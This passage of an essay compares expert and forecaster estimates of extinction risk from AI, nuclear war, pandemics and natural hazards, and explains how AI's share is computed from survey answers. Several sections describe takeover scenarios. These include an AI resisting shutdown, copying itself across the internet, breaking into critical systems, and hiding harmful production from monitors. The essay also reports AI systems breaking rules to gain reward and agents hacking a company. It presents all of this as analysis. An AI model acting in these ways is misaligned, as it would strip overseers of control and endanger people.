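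The superforecasters and Ord roughly agree on the ratio of nuclear to natural risk, which is about 17 to 1 for the superforecasters and 10 to 1 for Ord. They disagree on the ratio of AI to nuclear risk. Ord thinks AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters think it about 5 times as likely to cause extinction. Part of this difference may come from Ord's broader definition of catastrophe. Hadshar says that they agree on the ratios between all three risks and disagree only about how large the risks are, which is wrong for AI and nuclear risk.

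### Biology in third place

The superforecasters estimated that nuclear war was 7.4 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Ord ranked the two risks in the opposite order, with engineered pandemics far ahead.

According to Williams, every group in the XPT ranked biological risk lowest of the three human-made sources, for both extinction and global catastrophe. The groups she lists are superforecasters, experts as a whole, domain experts, experts answering outside their own field, and generalists who study existential risk.

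The domain experts in the table above are an exception to this claim. The biology experts gave pathogens 1.01%, nearly twice the 0.55% that the nuclear experts gave nuclear war, so biology ranks second among domain experts and nuclear war third. The claim is more convincing for the groups whose members rated all three sources. Even in those groups, biology's low rank comes from survey answers that nobody had to explain or defend.

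Some readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found the nuclear figures surprisingly high. One of them, quoted in the discussion under the post, had read the forecasters' reasons and thought they had considered the right factors but still put the probability of extinction far too high. The nuclear experts' estimate is more than five times Ord's, although his also covers outcomes other than extinction. If the critic is right, the gap between AI and nuclear risk should be larger than the XPT suggests, and biological risk may rank higher than third.

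### How they would spend money and people

In surveys at the start and end of the tournament, the institute also asked participants how they would divide resources among the risks. The first question was about an extra $10,000 to spend on avoiding existential risk. The second was about 100 new researchers, all able generalists. The third was about $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes.

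Two groups each answered three questions in two surveys, giving twelve allocations in total. Hadshar reports that AI received the largest share in eleven of them. The exception was the superforecasters' final division of the $50 billion, in which nuclear risk came first and AI second. In both surveys, both groups gave AI a smaller share of the $50 billion than they gave it in the other two questions.

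The wording explains much of this. The best use of an extra $10,000 depends on which risks are short of money as well as which is largest. A participant who thought governments already spent heavily on nuclear security and almost nothing on AI safety could reasonably give the money to AI while regarding nuclear war as the greater danger. That reason doesn't apply in the imaginary world with no existing spending. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, which fits their putting nuclear risk first in that world.

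The allocations are therefore poor evidence of AI's share of the risk but better evidence of priorities. The two groups agreed much more about priorities than about probabilities. Superforecasters who put the probability of extinction from AI well under 1% would typically still assign the next researcher to work on it.

### Why so few people changed their minds

| Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Before any discussion | At the end |
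|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |

The gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters halved, from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, almost entirely because the experts lowered their forecasts. The experts' final figure was still 8 times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the change is statistically significant by a conventional test if the forecasts are treated as independent, but that he would not put much weight on it. The experts may have responded to news about AI safety that summer instead of to the superforecasters' arguments. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) found "minimal convergence" across the whole tournament, and AI is one of the few topics where the groups moved closer.

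The teams' arguments about AI, which Hadshar summarises, were serious enough to have changed some minds. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, that millions of people live in remote places where an AI would have little reason to hunt them down, and that humans would fight back. They also expected regulators to keep AI away from critical systems. The worried participants answered that an AI could use biological or nuclear weapons or attack supply chains, and that it would need to succeed only once. They thought people would hand critical systems over to AI anyway because it would run them much more efficiently.

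The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed less about how capable AI would become than about what effects it would have. The AI experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. Their median dates for the first year in which AI would have written three bestsellers were 2038 and 2050, respectively. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The superforecasters seem to have expected very capable machines but thought that institutions would absorb them slowly and safely.

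Karger followed the discussions as they happened, and their quality varied widely. A few reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In some, an expert would cite Ord's figure, a superforecaster would reply that this was "one random philosopher's beliefs" and not evidence, and neither would make any progress. In others, someone pointed out a fact that the other person had overlooked, and that person revised their forecast.

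Several participants blamed the format in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One wrote that everything took longer than expected, with a single early pandemic forecast taking about 90 minutes, and that other people often took more than a week to reply, by which time the details had been forgotten. Teams had a dozen or so members, most of them identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant had wanted video calls, and doubted that comment threads could change anyone's mind on such complicated subjects. Among experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Karger accepts that this makes it harder to measure how much people changed their views, but he thinks those who left would probably not have changed theirs much.

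Karger, Tetlock and their co-authors offer a less flattering explanation in the journal version of the study. It would be puzzling for ideal reasoners, who revise their beliefs in proportion to the evidence, to go months without changing their minds. They think the result makes more sense if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where nobody would ever prove them wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The same participants overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run.

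A later project by the institute tested whether a better format would have helped. It brought together 22 people in two groups, one worried about AI and one sceptical, whose initial estimates of extinction risk were about 25% and 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI alone. Karger judged that by the end they largely understood each other's arguments, but their estimates had barely changed. The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer together. The best one they found would be expected to close only about 1 point of the 25-point gap. The comment threads and slow replies that people complained about were therefore probably only a minor reason for the disagreement in the tournament.

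In the same project, the worried and sceptical groups agreed that there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100. When the organisers extended the deadline to 1,000 years and widened the outcome to include AI disasters that kill at least half of humanity, the worried group put the risk at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Many of the sceptics apparently thought that AI was dangerous but that the danger would take longer to arrive.

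In the XPT, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens. Karger suspects this reflects an underlying belief about how fragile or resilient the world is, though he adds that some participants may have expected AI to make the other risks worse. A general belief that the world is fragile would raise a person's estimate of the total risk without necessarily changing AI's share of it. Two participants could therefore disagree about whether the risk of extinction was 1% or 10% but divide it among its causes in much the same way.

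## Why do many researchers rank AI above pandemics and nuclear war?

Researchers who rank AI first mostly argue that people would probably survive a pandemic or a nuclear war and rebuild, but might never recover from losing control to machines. A hostile AI could hunt down survivors, which a virus cannot do. It could also take permanent control without killing many people. The argument about permanent control is more convincing, but it matters only to people who count permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe, and it assumes that humanity could rebuild after other disasters.

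### Who would be left alive?

In 2025 Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, looked for ways in which an AI could kill everyone. They expected to find no conclusive threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they concluded nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. Firing all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would raise less ash than the impact that killed off the dinosaurs, and could not irradiate all the farmland. They considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger.

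The superforecasters in the XPT seem to have reasoned similarly. Dividing their median probability of extinction by their median probability of a global catastrophe roughly shows how often they expected a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity to end up killing everyone.

| Source, by 2100 | Global catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction divided by catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | About 18% |
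| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | About 2% |
| All pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | Under 1% |

The last column is approximate. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were the most likely cause of a global catastrophe, but they ranked AI first for extinction because they thought an AI catastrophe, if it happened, was about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to leave almost nobody alive.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the XPT's figures to estimate the chance that an engineered pandemic would end humanity. It assumes that nobody can build an extinction-level pathogen today, and that the yearly risk will be constant once somebody can. The estimate is 0.2% using the superforecasters' figures and 3.9% using the domain experts', so even on the higher estimate, about 96 out of 100 such pandemics would leave survivors.

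Sceptics in the XPT argued that an AI might leave survivors too. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that about 10,000 people worldwide belong to uncontacted peoples, which is twice the XPT's threshold for extinction. Another compared isolated villagers to raccoons, which humans don't exterminate because they pose little threat. A third asked why an AI in need of resources would limit itself to the Earth when far more exist elsewhere.

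This argument works well against the idea of an AI hunting people down, but an AI could also kill people without looking for them. XPT participants with higher estimates suggested that it might change the atmosphere or cool the planet to suit its machines, regardless of the effect on living things. Vermeer's team found one way this kind of thing could happen, in which factories produce enough powerful greenhouse gases to make the whole Earth uninhabitable, although an AI would have to hide the effort from international monitors.

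The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI in control would not need to hurry, because people would probably never regain control and the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans. This answers the objection about logistics only if there is no deadline. The XPT's question was about extinction by 2100, so an AI that took a thousand years to reach the last villages would not count.

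### Permanent control and the chance of recovery

An AI that permanently took control would cause an existential catastrophe even if people survived. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a researcher who co-wrote the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* thinks it may be more likely than not that humanity will lose all power and die out, either gradually or in a quick takeover.

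*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why people might be unable to undo an AI takeover. Whatever its goal, an AI far more intelligent than people would have a reason to stop them from switching it off, since it could hardly achieve that goal once it was off. It might copy itself across the internet, break into critical systems to gain bargaining power, or persuade people to leave it running. Countries in earlier arms races risked being overtaken or drawn into a war. In a race to build superintelligent AI, the winner could also lose control of what it had built.

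Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are more cautious about calling the loss permanent. Handing over decisions to AI does not by itself make the loss permanent, because people may keep the right to overrule the systems, the means to replace them, and institutions that can change course. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why all of these would fail. That is hard to do, though easier for an AI that actively resists than for one that people have merely come to depend on.

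Permanence is a reason to rank AI above pandemics only if humanity would usually recover from a pandemic. History makes Ord fairly optimistic that it would. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, quotes Ord's observation that the great bubonic plagues killed 25 to 50 per cent of people in the affected regions without causing a continent-wide collapse of civilisation. But most people then lived close to where their food grew. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a modern scenario in which one or more pathogens disrupt food, water, power and policing together. Vermeer says that a few thousand people could revive the species. Even if they did, their descendants might never rebuild an industrial economy.

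The existential risk from pandemics depends heavily on whether survivors could rebuild. Suppose, for illustration, that pandemics have a 5% chance this century of destroying civilisation everywhere while leaving survivors. If the survivors fail to rebuild in one case out of fifty, this adds 0.1 percentage points to existential risk. If they fail in half of all cases, it adds 2.5 points, nearly as much as the XPT's AI experts gave to extinction from AI. No industrial civilisation has ever collapsed worldwide, so nobody knows which failure rate is closer to the truth. Researchers who rank AI far above pandemics are assuming something close to the lower rate. A broad definition of recovery also supports their ranking. Sienicki and Sienicki require survivors to restore only enough capacity for a viable human future, not today's institutions or technology.

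### What humanity's long survival rules out

The case for ranking natural hazards far below AI is more solid, because humanity has lived with them for a very long time. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) assumes that all natural causes together, including ones nobody has thought of, have a constant yearly chance μ of ending humanity. The chance of surviving for t years is then e^(−μt).

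The values of μ they can rule out depend on how unlikely they allow humanity's survival to have been. Suppose they reject any rate that would have given humanity less than a 1 in 10 chance of surviving. Setting e^(−μt) equal to 0.1 gives μ = 2.3/t, which is about 1 in 87,000 a year when t is the 200,000 years since the first modern humans. Their more cautious limit of 1 in 14,000 a year rejects only rates that would have made the chance of survival one in a million or less.

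| Length of the record | Yearly limit if survival had a 1 in 10 chance | Yearly limit if survival had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans, fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (modern humans, fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The often-repeated figure of 1 in 870,000 therefore combines the longest record with the less cautious test. The most cautious limit in the table is about sixty times higher, but still only about 0.7% per century.

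Survivorship bias could make past danger look smaller than it was, because only a species that lasts long enough to develop science can study its own past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that if the danger had been great, most species that developed science would have done so unusually fast, and would find a short record behind them. When they modelled the development of science as a single chance event, the bias raised their limits on the risk by less than a factor of two. The method fails only if science needs close to 200,000 years to develop and almost never arrives early. They find this implausible, partly because some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere.

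The same formula shows why past survival offers little reassurance about new technologies. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. With t = 81, the 1-in-10 test rules out only yearly extinction rates above about 2.8%, and at that rate humanity would have an even chance of dying out within 25 years. For AI systems far more capable than people, there is no record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the extinction risk that year would still have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes.

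Modern conditions can also make a natural hazard worse, as when air travel spreads a disease that would once have stayed in one region. Even so, anyone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year would have to believe that modern life has multiplied the danger by at least 14, and by as much as 870 on the strictest limit. But the limits apply only to extinction. Early humans had no industrial civilisation to lose, so their survival doesn't show whether people today could rebuild one after a huge eruption. The survival record is therefore good evidence that natural extinction is very unlikely, but it doesn't help rank AI against engineered pathogens or nuclear war.

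### The case for a much lower AI figure

No machine has ever taken control of a society, and some scholars think this makes any large probability hard to justify. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. Their point is correct, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% and Ord's 10%.

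Researchers also disagree about how an AI would kill everyone. Vermeer's team concluded that it would need four things: a goal that involves human extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and keep its secret, and the ability to keep operating without human support after society collapsed. They thought none of their scenarios could happen by accident, but considered it plausible that someone would create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

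Rendall and colleagues think an AI could be dangerous without aiming at extinction. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant. Like Pamlin and Armstrong, they think a capable AI might seek power and resources whatever its goal. Training may not prevent this, because trainers reward an AI for what it does, largely without knowing why it does it. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that an AI might seek power and resources but point out that not every capable AI must. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the existential risk from power-seeking AI is large or that there is none.

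Taking permanent control requires less than causing extinction, because the AI would not need the goal of killing anyone and could keep people alive to run the power stations. Two of the four conditions on Vermeer's list then no longer apply, so sceptics have to rely on the other two.

One reason AI ranks so high is uncertainty about the mechanism. Someone who gives a 10% chance to a theory that puts the risk from AI at 30%, and otherwise thinks there is no risk, should estimate the risk at 3%, the same as the AI experts' median in the XPT. It is harder to reach 3% for nuclear war because existing warheads can produce only so much soot and radiation. Rendall and colleagues regard it as a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run, but if most nuclear wars leave survivors, extinction is much less likely than war.

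This reasoning is weakened by the fact that it applies to any technology people understand poorly. In 2008 it would have applied to nanotechnology weapons, which tied with AI in the Oxford survey but have since ranked much lower. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* includes nanotechnology among several past scares, and describes a talk in which Ord argued mathematically that people should expect to overestimate most newly identified risks. This is a reasonable warning about AI estimates from 2008, but it is less relevant now because AI has advanced enormously since then and molecular nanotechnology has not.

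Some XPT participants gave low figures mainly because they doubted that AI would become capable enough to be dangerous. Their teams argued that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was a dead end or would need another fundamental breakthrough. They also pointed out that AI enthusiasts had a record of predicting human-level machines too soon.

Most of these doubts about progress are now out of date. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Across that question and three other tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The successful systems were still based on deep learning. The forecasters overestimated progress in carbon removal, so they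 were not simply cautious about all technology. They expected machines to be removing between 0.3 and 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The XPT's forecasts underestimated AI progress, which counts against dismissing AI forecasts as hype.

The teams' doubts that AI would escape human control also have less support now. Some expected people to confine each AI to a narrow function, build in fail-safes and always keep a human in charge. Rendall and colleagues report that AI systems already knowingly break rules when this helps them get a reward. They cite investigations of two incidents from the summer of 2026, one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another at the UK's AI Security Institute. Both incidents were tiny compared with a global catastrophe, so they are evidence that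 an AI might ignore its limits but not that it could defeat the world's armies.

The objections about logistics and motive are about as strong as they were in 2022. An AI that wins mathematics medals may still have no reason to kill people in remote places such as the Sahara. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between XPT participants' accuracy on questions with known answers and their estimates of long-term risk, so the people who underestimated AI's progress were not consistently the ones who gave low estimates of extinction risk.

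### Is the biological figure too high or too low?

Engineered pandemics rank second to AI among the named risks in Ord's table, at 1 in 30, so AI's lead depends partly on whether that estimate is sensible. The main argument for a high estimate is that biotechnology is becoming cheaper and easier to use. Ord reasons that as more people become able to make dangerous pathogens, it becomes more likely that one of them will want to cause a catastrophe. Williams reports that several XPT forecasters also thought it would be easier to create such pathogens than to defend against them.

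Worry about biological risk has some basis in history. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists at its height and had lethal accidents. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members included trained biologists, tried and failed to make a biological weapon. In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to research aimed at creating "mirror bacteria", a fundamentally different form of synthetic life, because they feared a risk of unprecedented scale.

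Thorstad examined each of Ord's arguments and found very little support for his estimate of 1 in 30. An expert he quotes says that the Soviet bioweapons programme, despite its size, never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a war, or even a battle. A thousand-page report for the US government on the most dangerous kinds of pathogen research modelled at most 80 million deaths, about 1% of humanity. States that want a deterrent already have nuclear weapons, which are easier to aim than pathogens. Thorstad also denies that Aum Shinrikyo sought to destroy humanity. Even if it had, he says, Ord would still need to show that such a group could acquire the means.

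Thorstad is just as doubtful about natural pandemics. He knows of only one mammal species confirmed to have been wiped out by disease, a rat on Christmas Island. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a count in which infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Both claims can be true because disease can contribute to the extinction of a species that is already in decline. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that if pathogens ever contribute to human extinction, it will most plausibly be in combination with something else.

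One reader replied to Thorstad that Ord's estimate covers the whole century, and that amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than it was in 2023, though nobody can have direct evidence of that yet. Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 covers all natural pandemics, including some that could be far deadlier than COVID-19, while Thorstad's argument was that COVID-19 would not cause a single existential catastrophe if it happened 10,000 times. Other readers questioned Thorstad's claim that most experts disagree with Ord, because they traced the evidence for it to two papers with seven authors in total and a four-person panel.

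The XPT's biology experts did not dismiss the risk, giving a median estimate of about 1%. But the organisers had recruited some of them through groups that work on existential risk, and expected them to be more worried than people at an ordinary health security conference. Nobody has surveyed a representative sample of biologists on this question. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* also explains that there is still disagreement about how much AI will add to the danger.

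Thorstad is right that most of Ord's evidence concerns outbreaks far short of extinction, but this doesn't automatically strengthen the case for ranking AI first. Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and earlier parts of the same series also criticise estimates of AI risk. A reader who lowers Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for pandemics because of Thorstad's argument, but keeps Ord's 1 in 10 for AI without applying the same test, will exaggerate how much greater the risk from AI is.

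### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

Two people can agree on every forecast and still rank AI and pandemics differently. Suppose both think AI has a 4% chance of taking permanent control this century, which includes a 1% chance that it kills everyone. Both also think engineered pandemics have a 2% chance of killing everyone, and that humanity would recover from any lesser pandemic. If one of them counts only extinction, that person will consider pandemics twice as dangerous as AI, while the other, who also counts a permanent loss of control, will consider AI twice as dangerous as pandemics.

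It is a question of fact whether isolated communities would escape a pathogen, whether a capable AI would seek power, and whether people could ever take that power back. Experiments and incidents can provide some evidence but are unlikely to settle these questions soon. Recovery from a collapse is partly a matter of definition. Researchers can study how quickly survivors might restore farming or electricity, but they also have to decide how much survivors must restore before the collapse no longer counts as permanent.

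Whether a comfortable life under AI rule would be a catastrophe is also a matter of judgement. Some writers have suggested that a superintelligent AI might adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and perfectly rational. Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can count on this. But someone who expected it, and didn't mind humans no longer being in charge, would not count AI rule of this kind as an existential risk, however likely they thought it was.

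## How is a share calculated from survey answers?

Most surveys ask for the probability of each source of risk separately, and sometimes for the probability of all sources together, so anyone who wants to know AI's share has to calculate it from the answers. The choice of method can change the result greatly. For example, AI accounts for either 38% or 81% of the risk of extinction by 2100, depending on how the share is calculated from the XPT superforecasters' medians.

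### Asking for the shares directly

Asking each person to divide 100% among the sources would be simpler, but no published survey seems to have done this with risk researchers. The closest is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which was sent to 135 researchers and got 75 replies. Respondents divided their probability among five AI scenarios and an "other" option. The survey covered only risks from AI, so it gives no estimates for pandemics or nuclear war.

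Public forecasters have answered a more direct question. In *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), Tamay asked Metaculus users how likely it is that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure. The answer is AI's share, with no division needed. After 368 people had answered, the median was 35% and the mean was 40.2%, so the share still depends on which average is used. The Metaculus forecast was 30% with 384 forecasters and 25% with 468.

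Metaculus asks about each cause in a separate question with its own group of forecasters, so the answers don't have to sum to 100%. At one point they were 34% for AI, 30% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 21% for other risks, 11% for natural pandemics, 6% for climate change or geoengineering and 3% for nanotechnology, a total of 132%. Scaling the total down to 100% would give AI 26%, but this would be valid only if the forecasters had overestimated every cause by the same proportion, and there is no particular reason to think they had. Metaculus listed only 30 forecasters on one copy of the "other risks" question.

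### Medians that do not add up

The XPT has the opposite problem, because its risk estimates for the named sources add up to less than its estimate of the total. Hadshar explains that the organisers asked about the total separately and did not calculate it from the answers on each source. The named sources in this table are AI, nuclear war, pathogens, and natural hazards such as asteroids.

| Extinction by 2100 (medians) | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
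|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| All named sources, added up | 0.47% | 4.56% |
| Any cause, as participants answered | 1% | 6% |
| AI's share of the named sources | 81% | 66% |
| AI's share of the stated total | 38% | 50% |

The named sources account for less than half of the superforecasters' total. The gap is wider for extinction by 2050, where the superforecasters' median for any cause was 0.3%, but AI, nuclear war and natural hazards add up to only 0.04%. Nobody forecast extinction from pathogens by 2050, but the median for 2100 was 0.012%, which is far too small to fill the gap.

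The part of a total that the named sources don't account for may not be a risk that people really believe in. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* subtracts the superforecasters' figure for engineered pandemics from their total and concludes that they believe in a 0.9% risk of extinction from everything else. (Plain subtraction gives 0.99%.) The other named sources account for only about half of that, and whether superforecasters really believe in the other half depends on why the gap is there.

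### Where the missing risk could be

Some of the gap may come from causes that the organisers did not list, such as unforeseen technologies. Ord gave more than a quarter of his summed risk to his two catch-all rows, so a large remainder is not absurd. But the superforecasters' answers about global catastrophe make it hard to explain the whole gap this way. Their medians for the named sources add up to 7.98%, and their median for any cause is 9.05%, which leaves 1.07 points. If unlisted causes accounted for both this remainder and the one for extinction, they would have about a 1% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity and a 0.5% chance of killing everyone. About half of the catastrophes they caused would then end in extinction, compared with about 18% for AI. A physics experiment that destroyed the planet would fit that pattern, but most other candidates would not.

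The medians for each source can also add up to less than the median for the total, even when everyone's answers are consistent and the list of sources is complete. Suppose three people each put the risk of extinction at 3%, but one attributes it all to AI, another to nuclear war and the third to pandemics. The median for each source is 0%, because two of the three people answered zero, but the median for the total is 3%.

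The mean risks for separate causes add up to the mean for any cause, provided that the same people answer every question and each person's answers add up. In the XPT's individual forecasts, converted to yearly risks and leaving out answers of exactly zero, the medians for AI, nuclear war and natural hazards add up to about 50% of the median for any cause. The means add up to about 90%, and pathogens, which are not in those data, would fill part of the remaining 10%. This suggests that much of the gap in the medians comes from using medians. It is not conclusive, because the most pessimistic participants influence the means most, and they may have attributed a smaller share of the risk to unnamed causes than the typical superforecaster did.

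The rows also come from different groups of people. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is the median of 88 forecasts. Hadshar also gives a median of 0.225%, about two-fifths lower, for just the 78 who answered follow-up questions about AI in the final survey. The pathogen figure comes from that final survey too, so 0.225% gives a like-for-like comparison. It makes the AI estimate about 19 times the pathogen estimate, rather than about 32 times.

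The problem is worse for the domain experts, whose 50% comes from dividing the AI experts' figure by a total from experts in every field. For global catastrophe, mixing the groups leaves almost nothing for other risks. AI experts gave AI a 12% chance of causing one by 2100, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that experts gave nuclear weapons an 8% chance. Those add up to 20%, which is the experts' median for all causes combined, including pandemics. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one is still 19%.

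Finally, some answers are inconsistent. One XPT participant recalled teammates who thought an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A crowd's forecasts can also be inconsistent, even if each member's are consistent. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* collects Metaculus forecasts from September 2023 that put the chance of near extinction (the death of at least 95% of people) by 2100 at 3.39% from AI and 0.27% from all the other named sources together. AI's share of that sum is 93%. But on a separate Metaculus question, according to *Is it so much to ask*, forecasters gave only a 0.3% chance of human extinction from any cause by the same date. Dividing the AI figure by that total would make AI responsible for more than 1,100% of the risk. That division isn't valid, because the two questions are not quite the same and different people answered them.

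### Three methods and three answers

With each person's individual answers, there are at least three reasonable ways to calculate AI's share. Take three invented respondents.

| Respondent | Risk from AI | Risk from any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| Ben | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Carla | 9% | 10% | 90% |

The *ratio of medians* is the middle AI figure divided by the middle total, taken from the first two columns. The middle AI figure is Ben's 2% and the middle total is 10%, so AI's share is 20%.

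The *median of individual ratios* is the middle value among the shares calculated for each person. The shares are 20%, 50% and 90%, so the median is 50%.

The *ratio of means* divides the average AI risk by the average total. The averages are 4% and 7.3%, which gives 55%.

The same three people's answers give AI a share of a fifth in one calculation and more than half in the next. The ratio of medians is low here because Ben's AI figure is the median, while most of the group agrees with his high total. With other numbers the ratio could be too high, and it can even exceed 100% when different people answer the two questions.

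Calculating a ratio for each person also has problems. Five of the 157 XPT participants who forecast extinction from any cause answered exactly zero, so their ratios are undefined. Someone who puts the total risk at one in a billion also counts as much as someone who puts it at one in five, although the first person may hardly have thought about how to divide such a tiny number among causes.

### How a few high answers dominate the mean

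If Carla became much more pessimistic and gave AI 45% out of a total of 50%, her share for AI would still be 90%. The ratio of medians would stay at 20% and the median ratio at 50%, but the ratio of means would rise from 55% to 77%.

The reason is that the ratio of means is a weighted average of everyone's shares, in which each person's weight is their own total risk. If person *i* gives AI a risk *a*ᵢ out of a total *t*ᵢ, then

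Σ*a*ᵢ / Σ*t*ᵢ = Σ (*t*ᵢ / Σ*t*) × (*a*ᵢ / *t*ᵢ).

At first Carla has 10 of the 22 points of total risk, so she has 45% of the weight. When she changes her answer to 50%, she has 50 of the 62 points, or 81% of the weight, and the group's result mostly reflects her opinion.

Real surveys contain people like Carla. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people in a 2023 survey of AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

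The XPT's individual forecasts show how this affects a share. The figures are yearly extinction risks from 2023 to 2100 for superforecasters and experts combined, again excluding zeros.

| Average | AI | Any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0129% | 0.0287% | 45% |
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 0.0136% | 40% |
| Mean | 0.120% | 0.165% | 73% |

AI accounts for more than half of the total risk only when the share is calculated with the ordinary mean. Using means instead of medians raises AI's share because the mean AI risk is about nine times the median, while the mean total risk is about six times its median. Of the 156 AI forecasts, the highest, equivalent to a 92% chance of extinction by 2100, contributes about 17% of the mean AI risk, and the eight highest together contribute at least 39%.

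Some of this comes from converting the forecasts to yearly risks. A 96% chance of extinction over the whole period becomes about 4% a year, while a 50% chance becomes about 0.9%. The first forecaster then counts more than four times as much as the second, instead of about twice as much. Averaging the original forecasts would reduce this imbalance, though the highest answers would still have the most influence.

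The geometric mean, which multiplies *n* answers together and takes the *n*th root, is less sensitive to high answers. When the same people answer both questions, the ratio of the geometric means equals the geometric mean of their individual ratios. The 40% is therefore a rough guide to how individual XPT participants divided the risk, though very low AI forecasts can lower it and the two groups of respondents differed slightly.

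Anyone comparing shares across surveys needs to check which average each one uses. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Metaculus's mean forecast of human extinction or near extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. AI's share is therefore about 60%, the same as Ord's share of his stated total. But the Metaculus figure is a ratio of means, so it could easily be 60% even if most of the forecasters attributed less than half of their own total risk to AI.

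### Choosing a method

The median of individual ratios best shows how a typical researcher divides the risk. If it is above 50%, at least half of the respondents attribute more than half of the risk to AI. The 2026 figure of about two-thirds from AI experts is a median of this kind. Medians for several sources need not sum to 100%, so subtracting that two-thirds from 100% does not give the typical share for everything else.

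The ratio of means is better for estimating what would probably have caused a catastrophe if one happened. Suppose a reader initially trusts Anna, Ben and Carla equally. In their original answers, Anna gave a 2% chance of catastrophe, and the other two gave 10%. A catastrophe is five times as likely on Ben's or Carla's view as on Anna's, so if one occurs, the reader should give Ben and Carla each five times as much weight as Anna when asking about the cause. The resulting weighted average is 55%, which equals the ratio of means. The large influence of pessimists is correct for this purpose, but only if they deserved equal trust to begin with. A reader who thinks the person who answered 92% is badly mistaken should reduce that person's weight before taking the average.

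The ratio of medians is not an exact answer to either question. It shows how the middle estimate for AI compares with the middle estimate for the total, and it is often the best figure available because the organisers published only medians. In that case it makes sense to report AI's share of both the stated total and the named sources, which for the XPT's superforecasters are 38% and 81%. AI has a leading share among the named sources either way, but we can't tell from the medians alone whether it has a majority.

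## Does the answer change with severity, deadline and wording?

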